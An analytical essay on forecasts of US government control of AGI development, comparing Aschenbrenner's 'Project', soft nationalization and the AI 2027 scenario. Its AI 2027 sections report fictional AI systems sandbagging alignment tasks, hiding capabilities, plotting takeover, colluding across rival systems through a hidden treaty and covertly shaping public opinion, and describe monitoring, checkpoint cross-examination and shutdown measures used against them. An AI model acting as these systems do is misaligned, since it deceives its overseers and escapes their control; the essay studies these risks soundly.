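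Deogin's objection is mainly about whether Aschenbrenner should have made the forecast, since a self-fulfilling prophecy is still accurate. Sears's cases support part of the forecast, since they suggest that great powers often put national security first when they feel threatened. Deogin adds that governments already tended to treat AI as a tool of national supremacy. But Sears's cases did not all end the same way, and most technologies never lead to emergency measures. Aschenbrenner claims that The Project is inevitable, but it is not if it depends on winning an argument in Washington.

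Deogin also thinks the forecast dismisses a pause in AI development too quickly. If AGI costs so much that only a huge government effort can build it, states could avoid it by not starting, which is easier than giving up something they already have. The Baruch Plan, the American plan for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the United States already had the bomb.

Private investment weakens this argument. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a project in which OpenAI, Oracle and two other firms committed $500 billion over four years to build data centers for AI. The New Atlantis says it looks like a step toward a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the money came from companies, not Congress. To pause development, the government would have to stop companies from spending their own money. And if companies can keep paying for the work, the government has less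 reason to take it over to keep it funded.

### Whether the dangers of a race would deter the government

Katzke and Futerman test the case for a race by accepting two of its assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that on these assumptions an American project would be extremely dangerous for the United States itself.

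China would have to expect a successful American project to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, so it would have a strong reason to stop the project through sabotage or a limited attack on data centers and chip factories. This danger would not arise if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but the energy use, construction, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably give it away. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but the race would then be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety.

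Better security would not solve the problem. It would stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and keeping up easily, but it would also give China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that strict secrecy could put off talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in one place would make it easier to destroy in a single strike, which is a reason to prefer several companies to a merged one. Aschenbrenner writes that the project must protect its data centers against sabotage or outright attack, but he does not consider that this danger might make officials hesitate to start the project.

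Katzke and Futerman use game theory to explain why a race is avoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. They think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs, with the United States first in each pair, are:

| | China holds back | China races |
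|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine, so with these numbers the United States should hold back even if it trusts China very little. But the result depends heavily on how much worse a race would be than mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each side, the United States would need to think China more likely than not to hold back.

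They also give an example in which a rational government would go ahead. The United States is close to building superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of the system. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds the system. If inspections could convince it that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, it would do better to wait.

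Whether governments would cooperate therefore depends largely on verification. Katzke and Futerman think verification could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. Telling them apart would be harder if the project grew out of commercial companies, as Aschenbrenner expects, since the same data centers might train both kinds of system.

The objection shows that officials could accept everything Aschenbrenner says about superintelligence and still oppose The Project, but not that they would. Governments have entered dangerous arms races before, and the need for trust that makes cooperation possible can also make it fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the objection and warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. A war could also lead the government to take control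 of AI companies, regardless of its earlier view of a race.

### Soft nationalization as a rival forecast

The most developed alternative to The Project, *Soft Nationalization*, appeared on August 27, 2024, twelve weeks after Aschenbrenner's essays. In it, Katzke and Deric Cheng, his colleague at the research organization Convergence Analysis, agreed with Aschenbrenner about why the government would act but disagreed about how. They expected the government to add measures as needed and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

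Critics call predictions of a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI work was closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Nvidia, which made most AI chips, was worth $3 trillion. Taking over such companies would be enormously expensive and provoke resistance from shareholders, courts and politicians. Policymakers also tend to believe that private competition keeps the United States ahead in technology, so they might fear that a takeover would end that lead. Lighter measures would probably protect national security at less expense.

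Much of this argues against state ownership, which Aschenbrenner does not mainly predict. A joint venture under defense contracts would not require the government to buy Google or Nvidia. It also would not involve tens of thousands of people, since he expects a core team of a few hundred researchers. The argument about competition does apply to his forecast, because a merger would end the rivalry between the leading American developers. The difficulty of separating an AI team from the rest of its company also applies, since Google's shareholders would have reason to object even if the government bought nothing.

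Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of measures, which they call policy levers. Each set runs roughly from mild to severe:

| Area | A milder measure | A more severe measure |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key company data | Permanent officials inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Approval or appointment of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | A national AI agency that absorbs the companies' teams |
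| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as the only distributor |
| Uses | Reports on how customers use models | State control of every use |
| Compute | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government employment of key researchers |
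| Research | Classification of some findings | State ownership of intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Reports on security incidents | Audits by government agencies |
| Containment | Isolated testing | An off switch in government hands |
| Shares | A minority stake | A full buyout |
| Profits | Limits on moving profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns |

Cheng and Katzke expect the government to choose a combination of measures in these areas that protects national security well enough and is legally, politically and practically feasible, then to add stronger ones if those prove insufficient. They do not predict the order in which it would act in each area. Their list includes a joint committee of officials and company managers, which they compare to the War Industries Board of the First World War. *AI 2027* later gave its fictional company a similar committee.

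Cheng and Katzke also describe three hypothetical cases. In one, set in early 2027, China and Saudi Arabia offer American AI researchers salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, and hundreds leave. The US government responds by restricting where key researchers can travel and work, placing officials in the companies and paying for joint research. In another, set in late 2029, intelligence agencies learn that China has developed swarms of autonomous drones that could break through American defenses. The government then requires AI companies to devote substantial resources to military work, obtains seats on their boards, demands security clearances and introduces permits for advanced chips.

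Cheng and Katzke's most severe case is set in 2035, when a biotech startup's AI model makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the company, employs its staff, bans private research on the technique and puts the team into a national AI agency. Even in this case, the government nationalizes only one small company and leaves the leading AI developers in private hands. Cheng and Katzke stress that the cases are illustrations, and they do not claim that any of them is likely.

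In all three cases, the government has time to choose a response to one problem before the next arises. None includes an intelligence explosion, Aschenbrenner's main reason for thinking ordinary regulation would fail. Gradual control is therefore more plausible if AI progress is gradual. If progress is very fast, officials may have to choose between taking command at once and having little influence.

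The rival forecast of soft nationalization is also hard to refute, for much the same reason as Aschenbrenner's. Commenters pointed out that governments sign contracts with companies and regulate most industries without anyone calling it soft nationalization. One of the writers agreed that the term did not fit many of the individual measures, especially monitoring and oversight. If the term covered all of them, almost any new AI policy would confirm the forecast.

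The two forecasts could also come true one after the other. A government that had already placed officials on company boards, given researchers security clearances and taken control of chip allocation would find a merger much easier. But it might never take that step. As Cheng told a commenter, it could control the uses of AI that matter most for national security, such as cyber operations and weapons, and keep the technology from China, while leaving most commercial uses to the companies. It would then have little to gain from owning the companies.

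## AI 2027: government steps from a defense contract to an Oversight Committee

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the US government tightens its control of OpenBrain step by step, much as Cheng and Katzke expected, but during an intelligence explosion. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a more engaging style. Like Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024.

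In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other American companies, and its main Chinese rival is the fictional company DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-4, and uses each one to speed up research on the next. AI 2027 expresses this speed-up as a multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate.

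The table lists the government's steps and the multiplier at the time of each one.

| Date | What prompts the step | What the government does | Legal basis | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI has become useful for defense work | Hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research | OTA contract | About 2 |
| February 2027 | Agent-2's hacking ability | Adds security requirements | The same contract | 3 |
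| Later that month | China steals Agent-2 | Adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team | Not given | 3 |
| May 2027 | A briefing on Agent-3 | Requires security clearances | The same contract | Between 4 and 10 |
| August 2027 | AI systems now dominate AI research | Wiretaps employees and draws up emergency plans | Not given for the wiretaps; DPA for one of the plans | 25 |
| October 2027 | A leaked memo about Agent-4 | Creates the Oversight Committee | Amendment to the contract | About 50 |

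### The contract with the Defense Department

Officials know that AI models have dangerous abilities well before they do anything about it. In late 2025 OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, which is good at hacking and could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons. The company reassures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests, and it releases Agent-1 to the public in early 2026.

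In AI 2027, the Defense Department hires OpenBrain in late 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify in a footnote that it uses an Other Transaction Authority contract with a DX rating, the higher of two priority ratings the government can give defense orders. The Defense Production Act gives these ratings legal force, so OpenBrain would have to put the Pentagon's work ahead of its other customers'. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they chose this arrangement to be concrete and are not at all confident that it is the most likely one. OpenBrain announces the contract quietly, and slow procurement rules delay the work.

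The Pentagon has ordinary reasons to sign this contract even if no one in Washington believes in AGI, because AI is by then a commercial success and has begun to replace some junior programmers. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed research to the scenario, later noted that the fictional contract resembles a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. The fictional contract matters mainly because officials later use it to impose security rules in February, clearances in May and a new governing body in October, without needing a new law.

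### The President decides against nationalization

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which can triple the pace of its algorithmic research. The company keeps the system secret, citing its dangers, though it mostly wants to use it for its own research. Only about 250 people, including several spies, know everything Agent-2 can do. Kokotajlo and Lifland count 200 OpenBrain employees, of whom 140 work on making the systems more capable and 10 on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The other 50 are officials: 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute. None are members of Congress or judges.

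In February, OpenBrain voluntarily presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it. It also hopes the White House will cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors.

Kokotajlo told Patel that a company could probably keep the President in the dark, but that this would be risky because he might nationalize the company in anger if a whistleblower told him. He and his coauthors therefore guessed that OpenBrain would deliberately frighten the President with demonstrations and then lobby him for help. Alexander added that OpenBrain might need the President to block laws aimed at an unpopular company, and that stressing national security would be the way to win him over.

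In February, officials are impressed by Agent-2's hacking, a capability the military already understands. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and defenders could not respond fast enough. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis it is dealing with at the time. These events don't depend on a president concluding from a demonstration of an AI office worker that superintelligence is coming, which Patel doubted would happen and Kokotajlo agreed was uncertain.

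In AI 2027, a cabinet member suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but others call this premature. A staffer writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The President defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." He puts off any major action and adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract.

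The result depends heavily on which advisers the president listens to. People from the technology industry have reasons to dislike the precedent of a government seizing a technology company, and in this scenario their view prevails. A president who relied on generals or intelligence chiefs might have chosen differently after reading the same memo. This part of the forecast is therefore less certain than the claim that officials would be alarmed.

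China steals Agent-2's weights shortly afterwards. OpenBrain's monitoring detects the theft, and the company's leaders tell the White House. Kokotajlo later told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that a theft of this kind was "quite plausible." The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and their first priority is preventing another theft. The simplest solution would be to close all the fast data links out of the company's data centers, but the centers need to exchange weights during training, so this would slow the research too much. The links between those centers stay open, with more monitoring and encryption.

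The President also approves cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because China has already isolated much of its computing from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

Aschenbrenner expected the discovery of Chinese spying to help bring about The Project, partly by alarming Congress. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of the best American system, and the government responds by adding guards. The story mentions no reaction from Congress. The people who respond to the theft have just accepted the argument against nationalization, and nobody reconsiders it. Whether a theft leads to a government takeover may thus depend on how many people learn of it.

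### Clearances, wiretaps and contingency plans

By May 2027 the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, which outperforms any human programmer. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about its implications, and most other officials still underestimate how fast AI is improving. The administration focuses on security. OpenBrain's employees work in an ordinary San Francisco office, go to parties and share houses with people from rival companies, and many of the company's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation.

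Under the contract, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models must get a security clearance within two months. Most employees do. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathize with AI safety, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. Losing these staff matters less than it once would have, since AI does so much of the work. The rule only partly works, as one spy, who is not a Chinese national, remains. Some of the same measures apply to OpenBrain's American competitors. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government knows nothing about Agent-3.

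Two months is a short deadline for a clearance process, but in AI 2027, OpenBrain makes more than a year's worth of normal algorithmic progress while its employees wait for their clearances. AI speeds up that progress by a factor of 4 in March and 10 by June.

Two events in July could plausibly lead to more government control, but neither does. OpenBrain's American competitors see that they are falling behind and push for immediate regulation to slow it down, but OpenBrain already has enough support from the President to prevent this. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best system. The week before, outside evaluators found that after further training on biological weapons data, the model was alarmingly good at guiding amateurs through designing a bioweapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying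 civilization. It doesn't stop the release because users can reach the model only through OpenBrain's servers, where its safeguards are hard to get around.

Aschenbrenner expected a demonstration like this one to help push the government into action, but AI 2027 gives it little effect. In that scenario, officials get used to alarming results while nothing terrible happens, and governments seem to have treated many past warnings the same way. Neither forecast is based on much evidence about what a president would do with such a test result.

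In August, when AI systems are clearly doing most of the research, the White House grasps what is happening. Defense officials seriously discuss whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave a rival defenseless against cyberattacks. The President, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, worries that the AI systems might be doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that tests have shown the systems are fully obedient.

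The administration orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further, tightens chip export controls and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. AI 2027 doesn't specify the legal authority for the wiretaps. American intelligence agencies normally need an order from a special court to wiretap people inside the country, so judges would probably be more involved than the story implies. To win goodwill, the White House also gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3. It tries to calm the public with job training and unemployment insurance.

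Officials also prepare for emergencies. If America's lead is in danger, the President could use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from OpenBrain's domestic rivals and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from a fifth to half. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to be a political and legal nightmare if the rivals' chief executives resist, but think the government might be able to buy their cooperation. The Pentagon drafts a plan to attack Chinese data centers as a last resort.

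A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI system escapes human control. It mainly fears that such a system would ally with a foreign enemy, since defense officials aren't especially worried about what it could do alone. Nobody knows how to prevent this, but officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for any data center where something suspicious happens. Diplomats also study arms control. China, which is behind, would like a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats are unsuccessful.

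### The Oversight Committee

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The system is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it. It performs better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Tools for detecting its thoughts also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. None of this is proof, but the safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. DeepCent is only two months behind, however, and company leaders fear that pausing would give China the lead.

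A whistleblower gives the alignment team's memo to the New York Times in October. The public, which already distrusts AI, learns of Agent-4, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. Congress issues subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the team. Many legislators want to stop AI altogether. America's allies are furious to learn that they have seen only obsolete models, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

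The White House is already nervous because the speed of AI progress has repeatedly surprised it for a year. It now also fears OpenBrain's power, and officials worry that the company's aims could diverge from the country's. These concerns, along with job losses and the suspicion that Agent-4 cannot be trusted, lead officials to tighten their control. They amend the contract again to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management body of several government employees and the company's leaders. They tell the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established the needed oversight.

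The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after intense employee protests. OpenAI's employees showed similar power in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. In the scenario, however, AI systems have been doing most of OpenBrain's research for months. In June, removing every human researcher would have slowed the work by half, and by October the loss would presumably be smaller. A White House that understood this would have less reason to give in, unless it feared more leaks or a public fight.

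In the Lawfare podcast episode *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo describes the committee as a merger of company chiefs and the government, "the president in particular." He told Patel that the President would appoint some members, who would sit with the chief executive and his people, and that the committee would vote on questions such as what goals to give a superintelligence. The story doesn't specify how many votes each side has or what happens in a tie. Officials therefore have a voice in OpenBrain's most important decisions, but it's unclear whether they could outvote the company's leaders.

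Because the two sides create the committee by contract, OpenBrain has to agree to it. Kokotajlo, who said he is no lawyer, sees the agreement as the result of threats on both sides. The White House can threaten to take control of the company using the Defense Production Act (DPA) and other powers, and OpenBrain's chief executive can threaten to fight in court and in public. Neither wants that fight, so they settle on a military contract that sets out who decides what. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project says more simply that OpenBrain's leaders sign to keep the President's favor.

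The bargain is plausible for a company that needs the President's protection, but it assumes both sides take each other's threats about equally seriously. The White House would have little reason to share power if it expected to win in court. If the White House expected to lose, OpenBrain could hold out for a weaker committee, perhaps a purely advisory one.

The committee's first big decision is whether to stop using Agent-4. Worried researchers argue that the whole project now depends on a system that may be plotting against it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that America would lose its lead by slowing down unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. The scenario then splits into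 two endings, one in which the committee accepts such a plan and one in which it slows down.

### Why OpenBrain stays private

In most of their steps, officials are reacting to a surprise, in turn Agent-2's capabilities, its theft, the speed of research and the leaked memo. The original Pentagon contract is an exception, and the surprising result of the bioweapon test does not lead the government to act.

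The officials' role also changes in October. Before then, nearly all their measures protect OpenBrain's secrets from outsiders. The clearances, added security staff and wiretaps give them little influence over which systems the company trains or how it uses them. The shutdown system is a partial exception. The Oversight Committee gives them their first real share in those decisions. On the scale of control introduced earlier, the United States moves from a defense contract with security conditions to having officials in the company's governance. It plans for a forced transfer of compute but does not carry one out.

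In AI 2027, fear of China encourages security measures but discourages anything that would slow the research. Because of that fear, data links stay open after the theft, a pause looks reckless, and the President has a reason to protect OpenBrain from its rivals' calls for regulation. He leaves the company in private hands for a related reason, since his advisers believe a takeover would ruin it. The argument against a takeover would be much weaker if officials decided that a state-run project could move faster.

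Congress and the courts play little part in these steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland call them "too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." Congress hears about Agent-4 in October, but subpoenas and hearings take weeks, and OpenBrain is by then making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. In the race ending, the committee forms about two months before superintelligence.

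This explanation depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion. Seven months pass between the arrival of the first superhuman AI programmer in March 2027 and the creation of the committee. At a fifth of that speed, which AI 2027 considers plausible, the same events would take almost three years. Congress would have time to legislate, judges could rule on the government's orders, and an election would take place. Congress might then create a government agency by law or block the President's arrangement with the company.

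The committee begins in the middle of an intelligence explosion, whereas Aschenbrenner expected The Project to start about a year before one. The AI Futures Project considers major intervention unlikely before a company has automated research engineering. It expects governments to consider extreme moves from about April 2027, when a company in the scenario has just done so. The two forecasts are closer on the form of government involvement. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the government pushes AI companies into "more of a defense-contractor-like relationship" without fully nationalizing them, which is similar to Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. But the leading American companies in AI 2027 are still separate in October 2027.

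### China's earlier nationalization

In AI 2027, China's leader commits to nationalizing AI research in mid-2026, about eight months before the American President receives his memo. He had long distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that China can no longer ignore the race. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, some of it smuggled, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain.

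By the end of 2026 the Chinese companies share model weights and divide tasks among their data centers. The Chinese government builds a secure zone at Tianwan, the world's largest nuclear power plant, with a huge data center and living quarters for researchers. Some companies still keep part of their computing power for other uses, and many older chips keep running services such as social media recommendations.

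Central control gives China better security, which is largely why the American cyberattacks in February fail, but it cannot make up for China's shortage of chips. In August, China still has 10% of the world's AI computing power, while American companies together have 70%. DeepCent's multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25, even though DeepCent has the stolen Agent-2.

Fear of losing the race thus has opposite effects on the two governments. China's leader centralizes AI development because his companies are behind, while the American President leaves OpenBrain alone because it is ahead. China's political system is another possible explanation, since its leader doesn't have to worry about lawsuits or a hostile legislature. It is unclear from the scenario how much each reason matters, but the American emergency plan suggests that being behind matters a lot, because the White House would seize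 rival American companies' data centers only if the country's lead were in danger.

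## AI 2027: the forced merger of the AI companies and who controls the result

In October 2027 the new Oversight Committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4, which the company's safety researchers suspect of working against them. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings of *AI 2027*, to continue in the race ending and to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The members hear the same arguments in both, and the outcome changes if two of the ten switch their votes. It is unclear from the story how the officials and the executives voted, or whether the officials were more cautious.

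The forced merger of the American AI companies happens only in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and his coauthors found less plausible than the race ending. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way that humans could stay in control from the same starting point, and that became the slowdown ending. They give no probability for either ending.

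### How OpenBrain stops Agent-4

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 had been using to coordinate. It doesn't shut Agent-4 down at once, because the people who want to move fast still have a lot of influence. The copies now have to send one another messages in English. Weaker AI models can read these messages, which helps the alignment team find Agent-4's lies.

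OpenBrain also vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project. Only about ten people at OpenBrain had at least a year's experience with alignment, so the newcomers increase its expertise fivefold. They are also less likely to share the company's assumptions. The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. Every version claims that the work is too complicated for people to understand. When the researchers ask detailed follow-up questions, the isolated versions cannot coordinate their answers and contradict one another.

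The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and had hidden this so that it could make the next system loyal to itself. OpenBrain's leaders then shut it down. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that most people would have needed far less evidence.

The replacement, Safer-1, still has the wrong goals, but it reasons in readable English, so the researchers would notice any serious plotting. It is also much less useful than Agent-4, multiplying the speed of algorithmic progress by 20 rather than 70.

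### The merger and its arithmetic

OpenBrain loses its lead because it has spent October training a safer model that is less capable than the one it had in September, while DeepCent has been catching up. In August, officials had planned to use the DPA if America's lead was in danger. It now is, so the decision to be careful results in the merger. In the race ending, OpenBrain stays ahead and the President never carries out the plan.

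In November 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The table shows how this changes each group's share of the world's AI compute.

| Owner | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other American owners | 50% | 20% |
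| China | 10% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 20% |

American owners hold 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenBrain starts with 20 percentage points of that and the others with 50. OpenBrain then acquires 30 of those 50 points. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the remaining 20 are too hard to integrate because that compute sits in small clusters, supports critical applications or would take too much work to secure.

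The merger gives OpenBrain five times as much compute as DeepCent, up from twice as much, while the American total stays at seven times China's. OpenBrain's larger lead matters more than it would have a few years earlier because AI systems now do all the AI research in both countries, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips.

The advantage takes time to matter. In December the two projects have systems of similar ability. By February 2028 OpenBrain's Safer-3 gives a research multiplier of 200 and DeepCent's system gives 150, so five times the compute has produced a multiplier only a third higher. These figures leave out the direct benefit of training on more chips, but they suggest that the merger alone did not restore the lead. American cyberattacks also slow Chinese progress, by about 25% in December and 40% in February.

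The merger also makes war more likely. China increasingly fears that the United States will build an insurmountable lead, and considers war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Katzke and Futerman had warned that an American superintelligence project would create this danger. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an inspection agency, but neither side trusts the other enough to reach an agreement that winter.

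### Why the rival companies agree

Before he uses the Defense Production Act, the President negotiates with the heads of the rival companies, who want to keep their power and have less confidence in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does. They agree to support a form of soft nationalization in return for concessions, including places in the project. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that this cooperation makes the merger politically and legally possible. The chief executives don't sue, and they accept token payments for their compute instead of holding out for enormous sums. In exchange, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure.

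A lawsuit would be dangerous mainly because of the delay. Safer-1 makes algorithmic progress 20 times faster, so even a court order that lasted a few weeks could erase OpenBrain's lead, which the merger is meant to protect. If nobody sues, no judge has to decide whether the DPA allows the President to force the merger, which is far from certain.

OpenBrain makes token payments for one and a half times as much compute as it already has. It had spent $100 billion on its data centers by late 2025 and kept building, so the full price would probably be well over $150 billion.

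The rivals' consent is plausible in some ways. In July they had tried and failed to get regulations that would slow OpenBrain down. A chief executive who expects to lose the race might prefer a seat on the body that controls superintelligence to running an independent company in second place. However, the people who get the seats do not own most of the chips. Shareholders, whom the scenario doesn't mention, would lose some of their companies' most valuable assets for a token payment, and they could sue even if the chief executives did not.

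The President also needs five companies to agree at the same time. If, hypothetically, each had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all five would agree is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The real chance would probably be higher, because each company that joins makes OpenBrain stronger and the others' prospects worse. One refusal might not matter much. If each company supplied an equal part of the 30 percentage points, losing one would leave OpenBrain with 44% of the world's compute, still more than four times China's share. The greater danger is that the refusing company would persuade a court to block the whole arrangement.

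### The rules of the merged project

After the merger in AI 2027, the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the President. The new structure balances the two groups, and the President oversees it. Executives who have thought less about superintelligence end up with jobs that will matter little once the AI systems improve.

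The members gradually realize how much power they have. If OpenBrain builds AI systems that follow human orders, someone has to give those orders. The company's Spec, the written goals and rules it trains its systems to follow, is vague about who that is but seems to put company leadership at the top of the chain of command.

A few members fantasize about taking over the world. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine how they might justify it to themselves. An executive might think he has to act before the President orders the AI systems to be loyal to him personally. The President might think nobody voted for the chief executive, so he should take control by executive order now and find a longer-term solution later.

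The committee adopts several rules to prevent this. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec. The AI systems must put the committee's formally approved orders above those of individual project leaders, and project leaders' orders above everyone else's. The Spec also emphasizes that the systems should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AI systems. All committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the models except consumers' conversations, and consumers cannot yet use the most powerful models.

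The rules mainly defend against what *AI 2027* calls secret loyalties. A few executives and security staff could alter the Spec so that the AI systems appeared to serve everyone but really obeyed that group. These systems could then build successors with the same hidden loyalty. The log rule makes it harder for members to plot with an AI system's help. Safer-1's readable reasoning also helps, because researchers who can spot an AI system's own plots can also spot its loyalty to a human plotter. This protection weakens by early 2028, when people can no longer fully follow Safer-3's reasoning.

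The rules protect the committee's members from one another more than they protect the public from the committee. If all the members agreed, they could change the Spec however they liked. The log rule does not give judges or Congress access to the logs. Even the members would have to rely on other AI systems to search them, since by February 2028 there are 400,000 copies of Safer-3 thinking at 75 times human speed. It is unclear whether "full committee" means that every member must agree. If it does, one dissenter could block a change that favored the President or a chief executive, but if the committee decides by majority vote, a large enough faction could impose it.

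The President has the final say on foreign policy, although he is one of ten to twenty members when the committee votes on the Spec. In February 2028, Safer-3 sets out three strategies toward China: doing nothing, racing to win, or making a deal. The President consults his advisers and the committee, then chooses to race.

### The 2028 election

The committee's power becomes a problem in March 2028, when the Vice President is running for president and most voters want AI progress to stop. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee members support different candidates, and because they can all read its logs, none of them can get its advice in secret.

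Some committee members say the government should be able to ask Safer-3 which policies people want, since good policies benefit the public as well as the candidate. Others answer that the same argument would justify giving the government's opponents equal help. The committee eventually gives both major parties the same access. Some members act out of idealism, but there is also an unspoken threat that someone will go to the press. The members expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if the committee decides who wins the election.

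By September the Vice President has gone from trailing badly to leading by five points. *AI 2027* attributes this to the administration releasing more information, a slower arms buildup and a peace treaty with China. The public release in May of a smaller version of Safer-4, OpenBrain's first superintelligence, may also have helped him. The smaller model has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI, and this would presumably benefit a candidate from the administration that oversaw AI development, even if both campaigns got the same advice.

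In AI 2027, voters at town halls ask the Vice President who controls the AI systems. He alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent demands more information and argues that Congress should be in control, not an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, which mostly satisfies the public, and he wins easily in November. The opponent's campaign gets its own AI advice with the permission of the committee he wants to replace.

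### Whether the committee gives up its power

The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray its own government. DeepCent-2 and Safer-4 then agree to divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4, and write a public treaty that hides the real bargain. By the time of the election, Safer-4 has accurately reported all this to the very small group it serves in the White House, but voters do not know about it.

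The committee also has to consider whose interests the Spec should serve, but its members mostly avoid the question. The options include all humans, only Americans, or the committee members themselves, with their views weighted equally.

In 2029, the year after the election, most people become much better off. Poverty largely disappears, and superintelligent advisers help people plan their lives. But even the richest tycoon ranks below the few people who control the AI systems. The government has a superintelligent surveillance system but uses it mostly to fight real crime.

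An appendix to *AI 2027* argues that the committee cannot hold this power indefinitely without using it. Voters would eventually realize how powerful it was and demand that it hand control to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to surrender its power or use its AI systems to undermine democracy. Kokotajlo and his coauthors consider both outcomes plausible.

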